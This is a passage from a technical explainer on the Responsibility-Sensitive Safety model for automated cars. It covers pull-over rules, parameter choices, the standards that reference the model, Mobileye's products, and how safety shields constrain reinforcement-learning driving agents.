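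With 330 metres to go, the car can still reach the shoulder, but only by letting the other car pass. To merge in front, it would also need a speed limit above 28 m/s, enough room behind the car ahead in lane 1, and a gap of at least 50 metres in lane 2, not counting its own length. The actual rule's condition is true if at least one such plan would work, and its response is to carry out a plan whose own condition holds. The rule requires less road than this calculation does, because the car may start braking during the lane changes.

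*Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) compares three versions of a car in two such situations: one with no safeguard, one with the original RSS rules, and one with the goal-aware rules.

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Cut in dangerously | Reached the goal safely but slowly |
| Original RSS | Safe, but never reached the shoulder | Reached the goal safely but slowly |
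| Goal-aware RSS | Braked, merged behind the other car and reached the goal | Accelerated, merged in front and reached the goal |

The second situation is more surprising because the stricter rules made the car faster. It could overtake assertively because it had a proof that the whole manoeuvre would work. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often such situations arise, but the first proves that a car can fully obey the original rules and still fail to make an emergency stop.

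### When the other cars change speed

The goal-aware rule for pulling over depends on a much stronger assumption than the original rules do. The other cars must keep a constant speed, whereas the original rule for following allows the car ahead to brake at any moment. A driver who slows down to make room would break the constant-speed assumption.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, solve this by combining the two. The car follows the goal-aware plan as long as nobody changes speed, and otherwise falls back on the original rules. They prove two guarantees:

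- If the other cars keep their speed, the car reaches the shoulder without a collision.
- If they do not, the car may miss the shoulder, but it still does not hit anyone in front of it. This assumes that nobody runs into it from behind.

The second guarantee depends on the state in which the first plan stops. A fallback is useless if it starts too late, so the goal-aware plan has to keep the full RSS distance throughout, even where a shorter one would be enough to reach the goal. Then, whenever someone changes speed, the condition for the original response already holds. Before a lane change, the car also checks the distances in the next lane.

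Eberhart and colleagues also let the car return to its main controller once the danger has passed. The car could then switch back and forth forever and never finish the manoeuvre, so they either limit the number of switches or use timers. They implemented the combined system and found that it stayed safe and reached the goal when possible.

### Proofs with help from a computer

Proofs on paper are easy to get wrong, as the corrections to the distance formulas have shown, and the number of traffic situations is huge. But checking RSS automatically is also difficult. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a 2018 attempt with "one button" reachability analysis tools that ran into difficulty. Most later work has therefore combined human guidance with software. Kobayashi and colleagues report that Mathematica was used for some of the calculations for the first goal-aware rules.

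Haydon and colleagues automated more of the process for a car turning across oncoming traffic. A person draws a separate diagram of each vehicle's behaviour, with stages such as approaching, waiting and turning, and chooses a proper response. The software combines the diagrams and works out a condition under which the response is safe. In experiments, the condition was safe, as they had proved, and was not overly cautious. The second result matters because a condition that was never true would also be safe.

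Kobayashi and colleagues used Event-B, a method for building a model in stages. The first stage is very abstract, and each later stage adds detail. Software lists the proofs needed to show that each new stage agrees with the previous one. They modeled the last two parts of the pull-over example in three stages each. The first stage describes only the car's position and speed. The second adds a complex main controller, a simple safe controller and a module that switches between them, and the third adds the exact timing of cruising and braking.

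The controllers work in short cycles, and a switch takes effect only in the next cycle. The second stage could be proved only if the main controller gave up control whenever two more cycles of full acceleration might break the condition. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the car is approaching its stopping point at 20 m/s. The car needs 50 metres to stop, but the switch must happen about 56 metres before that point.

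Looking ahead in this way serves the same purpose as the response time in the original formula. Because the safe controller takes over before the condition fails, the car never leaves the region where the condition holds, so that region is forward invariant. A car that starts to respond only at the edge of the region needs the larger set, with its countdown.

Kobayashi and colleagues had to complete every proof by hand, with the software checking their steps, because the model needed real numbers. Event-B supports real numbers only through an extension, and the automatic provers were too weak to deal with them.

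## Who sets the parameters, and who has adopted the rules?

RSS supplies formulas but doesn't set most of the numbers in them. Someone has to decide how hard other drivers might brake, how quickly they might drift sideways, and how long they take to respond. Those choices determine which accidents an automated car can prevent and how much space it needs on the road.

Weast illustrates the trade-off with a car that must never run into the car ahead. It would have to assume that any car might have the brakes of a race car, so it would keep extremely long distances, worsen traffic flow and probably annoy other drivers. The table shows the effect for two cars driving at 20 m/s when the assumed braking of the front car changes and the other limits stay as in the earlier examples. The last column gives the number of cars per hour that could pass along one lane if each was 5 metres long and all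 kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25.4 m | 2,370 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| 15 m/s² | 52.0 m | 1,260 |
| Instant stop | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Raising the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 10 m/s² covers harder emergency stops, but the lane then carries a tenth fewer cars. A developer can shorten the gap by requiring the car behind to brake harder. If it must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and the front car's assumed maximum stays at 8, the gap shrinks to 22 metres and the lane carries about 2,670 cars an hour. The car behind must then brake that hard every time the rules require it, even when this is uncomfortable for passengers.

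Hidden pedestrians make the trade-off much harsher. In its document on pre-crash scenarios, Mobileye considers a car passing a row of parked vehicles, any of which might hide a child running at 10 km/h. The camera would first see the child when the car and child were 0.3 metres apart along the road. A car driving at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 metres to stop, so it would have to drive even slower, below walking pace, even if it stayed 5 metres away from the parked vehicles. Mobileye rejects this as too defensive. The example assumes that a runner needs 15 metres to stop, which is doubtful. Mobileye's own limits imply a stopping distance of 5 metres for the runner. The restriction would then end about 5 metres from the parked vehicles, but few residential streets are wide enough for that to help.

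According to *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024), worst-case assumptions make automated vehicles systematically underperform. The paper describes a proposal to adjust the limits to each situation instead of fixing them once. A car could then keep shorter distances in easy conditions, but it would have to recognise those conditions correctly, and the paper notes that such decisions still rely on uncertain perception.

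### The numbers in use

Mobileye wants the industry and standards bodies to agree on reasonable parameter values, probably with help from regulators. Its scenario document gives values only for pedestrians, and researchers have chosen their own. The table lists values from work described in earlier sections, with a dash where a limit is not used or has no stated value.

| Source | Response time | Hardest braking by the front car | Braking by the rear car | Other limits |
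|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's open-source C++ library, suggested values | 2 s for human drivers | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² for an oncoming car in its correct lane; sideways, 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking |
| Mobileye's scenario document | 0.5 s | – | – | 2 m/s² for a pedestrian speeding up or slowing down |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, stationary car on a motorway | None | – | 10 m/s² | – |
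| Wang, lane changes | – | 10 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Front car's braking cut by up to half when the road ahead of it is clear |
| De Iaco and colleagues, swerving | 0.1 s | – | 2 or 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² sideways during the response time |
| Sidorenko and colleagues, worked example | Up to 2 s | 4 m/s² (inferred) | 6 m/s² (inferred) | 3 m/s² for acceleration by the rear car |

These values differ enough to change what "obeying RSS" means. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², Intel's braking rates require 40.4 metres between two cars travelling at 20 m/s, while Wang's require 17.8 metres. A car could pass one study's test at less than half the distance the other requires, so a reported result means little without its parameters.

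Few of the sources justify their numbers in detail. Intel derived its sideways limits from the width of a lane. Mobileye supports its 2 m/s² limit on pedestrian acceleration only with a footnote estimating the acceleration of the sprinter Usain Bolt at 3.09 m/s². The limit is about two-thirds of Bolt's figure, which makes it sound generous for someone setting off from a kerb, but an estimate for one athlete doesn't show how pedestrians move.

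### How often people break the distances

Recordings of real traffic are a better basis for setting the parameters. Under the limits in the table, almost a quarter of the lane changes in Wang's motorway recordings broke the rule. With the relaxed assumption about the lead car's braking, about 8% did. At junctions, almost one driver in five left less than Wang's half-second margin.

Intel's braking rates would have made the first figure worse, because with the same response time they require longer distances in nearly all cases. Weast also concedes that people often follow too closely to be sure of stopping if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. This could mean that the rules are too strict, or that human drivers regularly take a small risk without crashing. Recordings alone are not enough to tell which. If engineers set the limits to match what most people do, the car will take the same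 risk as ordinary drivers.

The same difficulty arises with pedestrians. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, has a working group on the assumptions that automated vehicles make about others. The group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move, and IEEE (2022) gives some of the speeds it found:

| Pedestrians | Speed |
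|---|---|
| Crossing at a crosswalk without signals | 1.5 m/s on average |
| Jaywalking at a junction | 1.8 m/s on average, 4.6 m/s at most |
| Walking in a laboratory | 1.8 m/s at most |
| Jogging in a laboratory | 4.0 m/s at most |
| Running across a junction | 12.4 m/s at most |

The fastest sprinters reach a top speed of about 12.4 m/s. At that speed a person covers 2 metres in 0.16 seconds, which is less than most assumed response times, while a person moving at 1.5 m/s takes 1.3 seconds. Somebody has to choose a maximum speed to assume between these two.

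IEEE defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Taken literally, this includes a sprint recorded only once, since anything researchers have observed has a measurable rate. The definition is useful only with a threshold, such as the 99th percentile that Wang used for pedestrian speeds, and choosing one means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

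### Gentle braking for human drivers

RSS can also be used with a human at the wheel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed this in *Vision Zero* to improve on automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard at the last moment when a crash looks imminent. The paper's title comes from a policy that the Swedish parliament introduced in 1997 to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the road.

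As of 2018, such systems usually acted when the time to collision fell to between one and two seconds. The time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed. It is a poor measure of danger because it does not account for the chance that the front car will brake. If the rear car is driving at 10 m/s and the front car at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold will not act until the gap is down to 2 centimetres.

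The proposed replacement, automatic preventive braking, starts as soon as the distance is unsafe under RSS. Sudden hard braking at that point would be alarming and might cause a crash from behind, so the car builds up its braking gradually. The rate at which acceleration changes is called jerk, and the system limits it to a value j. For a car that starts at a steady speed v_r, full braking takes T = a_min,brake / j to build up. If the car does not stop before then, the safe distance is:

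d_min = max{0, v_r·T − j·T³/6 + (v_r − ½·j·T²)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)}

The first two terms are the distance covered while braking builds up, and the third is the distance needed to stop from the remaining speed. The formula omits response time because it assumes the system can release the accelerator at once.

At 20 m/s, with the usual braking rates of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the following car would need a gap of 25 metres if it could brake fully at once. With a jerk of 2 m/s³, it takes two seconds to reach full braking and needs 44.3 metres. At 1 m/s³, it takes four seconds and needs 62.3 metres. A smoother ride therefore requires a longer gap, or earlier intervention if the driver gets too close.

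Engineers could also make a gentle braking system more sensitive and use it at high speeds, because a false alarm would hardly disturb the driver. A false alarm from an emergency braking system can be dangerous, so engineers restrict those systems to low speeds and tune them to avoid false alarms almost entirely, which makes them miss more real hazards. *Vision Zero* compares the gentler system to electronic stability control, which most drivers never notice, and proposes that drivers likewise be able to switch it off.

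### The estimate of 99%

*Vision Zero* cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, which found that vehicles with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The paper estimates that a new system, preventive braking, would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes.

The 64% comes from crash records, but the 99% is an estimate, not the result of a trial. The three researchers say they considered the sensing abilities of existing systems, and they suppose that the system fails in one out of every 100 dangerous situations. That would be a terrible record for a driverless car, but they argue that with a human driver still in charge, it is enough to eliminate about 99% of crashes.

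This works only if the system's failures are unrelated to the driver's. Low sun or fog can blind both a camera and a driver, in which case the system would fail more often in the situations that lead to crashes. Drivers who switch the system off get no benefit, and others might pay less attention because they trust it. The assumed failure rate could also be too high or too low. Braking earlier could plausibly prevent more crashes, but the 99% figure does little more than restate the assumed 1% failure rate.

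The paper's second stage extends the system to cut-ins, junctions and hidden road users. It would require cameras all around the car and a detailed map built from data that other cars collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected the cameras to cost about five to ten times as much as existing emergency braking systems. They argue that crashes caused by bad driving decisions would become rare in a region that made RSS compulsory for every vehicle.

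### Would traffic slow down?

*Vision Zero* examines whether accidents can be eliminated "without compromising traffic throughput" (a phrase from its full title), meaning the number of vehicles a road can carry. The paper contrasts its approach, preventive braking, with measures that slow everyone down. Cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, for example, makes a journey take about two-thirds longer. Preventive braking would intervene only when a driver is not being careful, so careful drivers would lose no time.

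The paper does not measure throughput or account for how many drivers are careless by its standard. If many people now follow more closely than RSS allows, making them all drop back will reduce the number of cars per lane. The jerk limit reduces it further. In the example above, a lane of cars at 20 m/s would carry about 1,460 cars per hour with a jerk of 2 m/s³ and 1,070 with a jerk of 1 m/s³, compared with 1,600 if everyone kept exactly two seconds apart.

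How RSS compares with the two-second rule also depends on speed. With the limits from the earlier examples and no limit on jerk, the two give almost the same throughput at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, RSS allows about 1,280 cars per hour and the two-second rule 1,660. In town, RSS gives higher throughput because its following distances are shorter than a car travels in two seconds.

These calculations assume a single lane of identical cars and leave out effects that could improve traffic flow. Crashes block roads, so preventing them saves time, and gentle early braking may cause fewer sudden stops further back. Finding out which effects are larger would take a trial or a realistic simulation. Until then, it is reasonable to hope that RSS won't reduce throughput in town traffic, but this looks doubtful on motorways, at least with cautious parameters.

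### What the standards require

The clearest case of adoption is in China. According to Mobileye, the China ITS Industry Alliance approved standard 0116-2019, which bases its definitions of minimum safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses on RSS. The standard is not a government regulation. Mobileye also lists ISO 4804 and ISO 21448 as relevant standards, but its descriptions of them do not mention RSS.

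IEEE 2846 is the standard most often linked to the model. It permits RSS without requiring it. The official scope, as set out in IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, does not name RSS. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers "shall" consider when they build a safety model. IEEE's overview from January 2022 lists them by situation:

| Situation | The assumptions include limits on the other road user's |
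|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving alongside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, and longest response time |
| Driving with someone behind | Highest acceleration, weakest braking and longest response time |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | Highest acceleration and weakest braking |
| Approaching a pedestrian who is crossing | Highest speed and longest response time |

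Most of these quantities are familiar from RSS. The overview gives them as symbols, without numbers, and allows a safety model to take many forms, including equations, general rules or a set of behaviours for particular scenarios. A developer could therefore consider every assumption on the list and still use a model completely different from RSS.

IEEE 2846 resembles RSS more closely in the part that is only informative, which describes features shared by the models contributed to the working group. For example, the models define hazardous situations and proper responses, and they distinguish the road user who starts a conflict from the one who responds. Mobileye says in its annual report for 2025 that RSS "inspired" IEEE 2846, which is a fair description.

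The same annual report describes the working group as one "that we lead", but the public record is less simple. Weast, who worked at Intel, chaired it for more than two years, but IEEE (2022) reported in June that he had stepped down and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. Waymo's involvement suggests that the standard is more than one company's project.

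IEEE has since published a recommended practice, 3321-2024, on how to use the standard. It covers ways to choose the relevant scenarios, update the assumptions as a situation develops, and find and check suitable values. According to IEEE, an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road users but does not prescribe how a vehicle must behave in them.

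IEEE 2846 identifies the limits developers should consider, and the recommended practice helps them choose values, but developers make the final choice. IEEE also excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group's own 2022 presentation nevertheless claimed that only IEEE 2846 provides "a framework for acceptable risk", but a regulator cannot use a framework without thresholds to decide whether a particular car is safe enough.

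### Numbers in regulations

In January 2022, IEEE found only two such assumptions in regulations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, classifies any braking demand by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Under Germany's regulation on automated vehicles, a car may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

The German provision can be used directly in RSS because it supplies a value for a_max,brake. A developer who adopted that value instead of Intel's 8 m/s² would have to leave a gap about five metres longer at 20 m/s. But the provision does not require the RSS formula, and other models can use the same value.

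The UN provision is less closely connected to RSS, resembling it only in using a numerical limit to separate ordinary driving from emergencies. IEEE presents the provision as a precedent for deciding what is reasonably foreseeable, but it concerns the automated car's own braking, not that of the car ahead. Using 5 m/s² in the formula as the hardest braking to expect from others would be a mistake. It would shorten the safe distance to 25.4 metres, as the first table in this section shows, and any driver who braked harder could cause a crash.

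Mobileye (2026) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review. TÜV SÜD compared the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities with the requirements of Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The review was an audit of how Mobileye manages safety, and RSS does not appear in the announcement, so the recommendation does not amount to official approval of the model.

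Among these documents, only the Chinese standard adopts RSS's definitions. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* calls RSS "widely adopted" on the road, which is true of its influence on research and standards.

### Who should choose?

Mobileye argues that regulators should set the balance between safety and efficiency, as they already do in part with speed limits. A driver who keeps to the limit takes a risk that society has accepted. In the same way, regulators would decide what counts as a failure by an automated car, and then how often failures may happen.

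Mobileye suggests, as a starting point, requiring automated vehicles to fail about as rarely as human drivers do. Its goal for its own driving policy is zero failures. The parameters determine what counts as a failure, so this goal is less ambitious than it sounds. If the parameters assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and its driver brakes at 9 m/s², a resulting crash need not count against the policy. Less demanding limits would make zero failures easier to achieve without making the roads safer.

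Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) suggests that countries could set the parameters differently. One might insist on larger gaps, while another might prefer cars that blend into traffic more smoothly. Weast also wanted the parameters to reflect local norms, since a safe distance in Germany may not be the same as in Italy. Yet Mobileye's annual report for 2025 promotes an RSS-based policy that "does not need to be tailored to specific driving cultures". These positions are compatible if the rules stay the same and only the parameters vary, but a company that sells one system worldwide has an interest in varying them as little as possible.

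More recently, the company has given developers a larger role. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) proposes that a self-driving system should fail no more often than humans do and should also eliminate unreasonable risk. It also proposes that the provider be open about where reasonable risk ends. Publishing the parameters would be a simple way to do that. The annual report describes the assumptions behind RSS as "plausible-worst-case" but gives no values for them.

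### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chip company NVIDIA has developed an alternative to RSS called the Safety Force Field. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues start from much the same position as RSS: a car cannot guarantee safety regardless of what others do, but it can guarantee that it does not contribute to an unsafe situation. If every road user could do so, there would be no collisions. They also want the car to manage ordinary driving, including lane changes in congested traffic.

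NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, part of the documentation for its driving software, explains the check. The car's software proposes a steering angle and an acceleration, and the system tests whether this command is safe if the car and everyone around it carry out a "safety procedure". If the command is not safe, the system replaces it with one that is. In the sample program, only the car corrects its command. Developers can add a lane map so that the safety procedure follows the lanes.

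RSS normally treats movement along and across the lane separately, with a formula for each. The Safety Force Field checks steering and acceleration together, and its lane map is optional, so it is more like the RSS rule for places without lanes, which checks whether two cars would collide if both braked. Like RSS, it can work with any planner that produces commands, and it needs assumptions about what other road users will do. A test that assumes another driver will carry out the safety procedure cannot guarantee that there will be no collision if that driver does not.

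### RSS in Mobileye's products

Mobileye wrote in 2023 that RSS "forms the basis" of the driving policy in its automated vehicles. The annual report for 2025 gives more detail about individual products:

- **SuperVision** lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in some conditions but requires them to watch the road. RSS constrains its driving decisions so that they comply with a formally proven model. Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025, to Zeekr, Polestar and other brands.
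- **Surround ADAS**, a cheaper system mainly for motorways, uses SuperVision's software, including the RSS model. It was not yet on the market.
- **Chauffeur** will let drivers take their eyes off the road in some conditions. Mobileye lists RSS among the components meant to make it safe and practical on a large scale.
- **Drive** is for vehicles without a driver, such as robotaxis. It builds on the technologies in Chauffeur, and Mobileye counts an RSS-based driving policy among the advantages of both.

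Mobileye's chips are in more than 230 million vehicles, but that is not the number of vehicles with RSS. Most have simpler driver assistance, and the annual report does not mention RSS in its description of the basic product. SuperVision is the only product on this list that had reached the market, and it still relies on an attentive driver. The sales figures do not show how often RSS intervenes or how many crashes it has prevented.

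Mobileye (2026) announced in June that it would start its own robotaxi service in a large American city in 2027, with about 100 vehicles at first. If that goes well, it aims for about 17,000 over the following five years. The service will combine Mobileye Drive with trip planning and fleet management from its subsidiary Moovit. As Popa (2026) points out in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, this will put the company in competition with some of the carmakers it supplies.

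The announcement refers to "robust safety frameworks" but does not name RSS, explain its role in the service, or give any parameter values.

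## How can the rules keep a learning agent out of unsafe states?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to work alongside a driving policy that could use machine learning. The policy compares the comfort and progress of possible manoeuvres, and fixed rules limit the commands it may send to the car.

### The original division of labour

The policy in the 2017 design does not choose directly between accelerations. With ten possible accelerations along the lane and ten across it, each step has 100 combinations, so looking one second ahead at ten steps per second gives 100¹⁰ sequences. Learning which small action is best is also hard. Starting a lane change now or a tenth of a second later makes almost no difference to the outcome, so small errors in the estimates can hide which is better.

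The policy instead compares whole manoeuvres, of the kind a driving instructor might suggest. Each one combines:

- one of 16 positions across the road (four positions in each of up to four lanes)
- one of 60 goals along the road, such as a target speed, or a place ahead of or behind a particular car
- one of 15 ways of carrying it out, which differ in timing and aggressiveness

That makes 14,400 combinations. The system computes a trajectory for each and scores it by its average reward. A trajectory may cover ten seconds, but the car follows only the beginning because the system decides again every 100 milliseconds.

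This simple score is usually good enough, but it leaves out what happens after the manoeuvre. Suppose the car is behind a slow truck and needs to take an exit further on. Overtaking the truck and then returning to the exit lane may be the best plan, but the score does not count the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using machine learning to improve the scores in such cases.

The split between learned and fixed parts is older than RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, divided the policy into two functions. The learned function produces "Desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and, for every other vehicle, a label for whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The second function, which is not learned, finds the one-second trajectory that best fits these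 desires while meeting hard constraints. The car must stay on the road and must not come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time.

That last constraint protects the car only if the prediction is right. RSS replaces the prediction with limits on what other road users may do, which makes a proof possible.

### Subtracting reward for danger

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained why they did not rely on the simplest way to teach an agent to avoid danger, which is to subtract reward whenever it gets into danger. Suppose an agent is learning to overtake. A crash has probability p and scores −r, while every other attempt scores between −1 and 1. Crashes then lower the average score by pr. If r is 1,000 and one attempt in a million ends in a crash, the average falls by only 0.001, and a more reckless policy could easily make up for this by completing slightly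 more overtakes.

To push the probability of a crash down to one in a billion, r must be far larger than a billion. But the scores then vary so much that the agent can hardly learn from them. Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper gives a lower limit for their variance:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

If p is one in a billion and r is ten billion, the variance is about 10¹¹, so estimating the average score to within about one point would take around 10¹¹ attempts. The agent would crash only once in a billion attempts, on average.

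In practice, researchers use much smaller penalties. Zhang, Kacem and colleagues trained an agent that can drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake in *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*. The agent loses 15 points for a crash at 5 m/s and 0.1 points for each tenth of a second of travel time, so a crash is penalized as much as a 15-second delay, ignoring the discount on later rewards. It also loses 0.1 points for each step in which it fails to brake when RSS classes the situation as dangerous, but the researchers do not depend on these penalties for safety.

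The advantage of penalties is that engineers don't need a model of how the car and other road users move. But Wang and Althoff point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* that changing the reward can improve safety but cannot guarantee it, either during training or afterwards.

### Removing unsafe actions before the choice

Guaranteeing safety requires a shield, a checker between the agent and the vehicle that removes or replaces unsafe actions. The checker may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields into masking, replacement and projection.

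Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of accelerating, 30% of holding its speed and 20% of braking. If accelerating is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and scales up the others, to 60% for holding speed and 40% for braking. Some agents give each action a score instead of a probability. With masking, they pick the safe action with the highest score, and they estimate how good the next state is using only the actions that will be safe in that state.

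The pseudocode below masks the actions of a car that is following another. Every half second, the car chooses whether to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 4 m/s². The check assumes that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² throughout.

```
every 0.5 seconds:
    measure the gap and both speeds
    safe = empty list
    for u in (+2, 0, -4):
        work out gap1, v_r1 and v_f1, the gap and the two speeds
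            after 0.5 s, if the rear car's acceleration is u
            and the front car brakes at 8
        if gap1 >= max(0, v_r1²/(2·4) - v_f1²/(2·8)):
            add u to safe
    if safe is empty:
        brake as hard as the rules allow
    else:
        carry out the action in safe with the highest score
    store the old state, the action, the reward and the new state
```

An action passes the check if the car could still stop in time after carrying it out for half a second and then braking at 4 m/s². If both cars are driving at 20 m/s, the front car stops after 25 metres. The rear car needs 65.4 metres if it first accelerates, 60 if it first holds its speed and 50 if it brakes at once. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres for the rear car to accelerate, 35 metres for it to hold its speed and 25 metres for it to brake at 4 m/s².

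Suppose the gap is 40 metres. After half a second of braking, the front car has covered 9 metres and slowed to 16 m/s, and it needs another 16 metres to stop. The table shows the check for each action.

| Action | Rear speed after 0.5 s | Gap after 0.5 s | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 m/s | 38.75 m | 39.13 m | Unsafe |
| Hold speed | 20 m/s | 39 m | 34 m | Safe |
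| Brake at 4 m/s² | 18 m/s | 39.5 m | 24.5 m | Safe |

The agent can hold its speed or brake. Suppose it holds its speed and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². At the next decision the gap is 39 metres, but holding speed for another half second would require 44 metres and accelerating would require 49.4. The agent can therefore only brake, and it stops with five metres to spare. If the front car had not braked, the agent could have held its speed again.

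The threshold for accelerating is the ordinary RSS safe distance, because the decision step here is as long as the response time. Below that distance, the mask is more permissive than the original rules. It would let two cars drive 38 metres apart at 20 m/s indefinitely, while the original rules would require the rear car to brake to about 19.6 m/s, which is slow enough for that gap. The mask permits the shorter gap because it checks the action the car is about to take, while the RSS formula allows for the hardest acceleration the car might choose. The mask keeps the car in the set described earlier, in which it can always stop in time.

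Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same check for a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. If the train is at position x with speed v, it may accelerate at rate A only if

x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

where T is the longest time until the next decision, B is the braking rate and e is the end of the track it may use. For a car, e is the point where the car in front would come to rest.

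Their shields can also start with cautious values and relax them as measurements arrive. If measurements showed that the rear car could always brake at 5 m/s² instead of 4, it could accelerate from a gap of 29.4 metres. An update must never reclassify a safe state as unsafe, because the car might already be in that state. The safety guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy.

Lane changes need a more elaborate mask. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff let an agent choose between changing left, changing right and staying in its lane. Their safety layer computes every place the surrounding vehicles could reach within physical limits and traffic rules. It then plans a trajectory for each action, adds full braking at the end, and removes the action if the car could collide with another vehicle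 or would end up in a state that is not permanently safe. The car never carries out this final braking, which only serves to prove that it could stop.

For continuous actions, such as any acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s², Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues rescale the agent's choice to fit the safe range. Their method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. That rarely suits a car following another, because the safe range near the front car still includes hard braking but not hard acceleration.

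### Replacing an unsafe action

With replacement, the agent chooses freely and the shield substitutes a safe action if necessary. Zhang and colleagues built such a shield from Intel's RSS library:

1. The agent chooses to drive, creep or brake.
2. The library checks whether the situation is dangerous.
3. If it is dangerous and the agent has not chosen to brake, the shield brakes.
4. Otherwise, the car does what the agent chose.

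The shield works the same way during and after training. It needs only one safe action, so it is quick and easy to build, but it can be abrupt. Suppose a similar shield controls the car in the example, which is 40 metres behind another, with both travelling at 20 m/s. If the agent chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car keeps its speed, half a second later the gap is 40.5 metres and the safe distance has fallen to 29.4 metres. The agent can then accelerate again, and before long the shield must brake again.

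Braking must also be safe. Wang and Althoff list an RSS-based replacement method for intersections as having no formal guarantee, because it assumes that braking there is always safe. A car that brakes halfway across an intersection may stop in the path of another. The RSS rules for intersections therefore let some cars drive on, so a shield that always brakes does not fully implement them.

Some substitutes are better than a fixed command to brake. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a software tool for masking (which they call pre-shielding) and replacement (post-shielding). Users can have an unsafe choice replaced with a fixed action, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent scores highest, which interferes least with what the agent has learned.

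### Moving to the nearest safe action

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest action that passes the safety check, which the shield finds by solving an optimisation problem. In the example with a gap of 40 metres, the car could safely accelerate at up to about 1.86 m/s², so the shield would reduce a choice of 2 m/s² to that value. The table compares all four methods in this situation.

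| Method | What happens if the agent prefers to accelerate at 2 m/s² | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the agent loses reward | No |
| Masking | The car holds its speed or brakes, whichever the agent scores higher | Yes |
| Replacement with braking | The car brakes at 4 m/s² | Yes |
| Projection | The car accelerates at 1.86 m/s² | Yes |

The three guarantees hold only while the shield is in place, and only if the check is correct, other drivers stay within the assumed limits and a safe action exists.

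Wang and Althoff apply projection to whole trajectories. Their agent proposes a series of commands, and the safety layer searches for the series closest to the proposed one, measured by total squared difference, that keeps the car within its physical limits, keeps it clear of everywhere the other vehicles might go, and leaves it in a permanently safe state. The safety layer plans movement along the lane first and then movement across it, which keeps each optimisation problem simple enough to solve quickly.

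In theory, projection gives the smoothest ride of the three shields, but Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues advise against it unless engineers already have a suitable formula for the constraints. The nearest safe action usually lies right on the edge of the safe range. If the rear car in the example accelerates at 1.86 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car must brake at its full 4 m/s² half a second later, with no margin left. A small rounding error can then make the projection problem unsolvable. Several unsafe proposals in a row also leave the agent with fewer and fewer safe actions. The researchers suggest moving the action slightly inside the safe range instead.

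### What a shield changes about learning

Reinforcement learning programs store what the agent did, what happened next and how much reward it received. With replacement or projection, the agent's choice and the action carried out can differ, so the program has to store one or the other. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate but the shield brakes. If the program stores "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating towards another car leads to a safe slowdown, and it has little reason to stop choosing that action. If the program stores "brake", the record is accurate, but the action did not come from the agent's policy.

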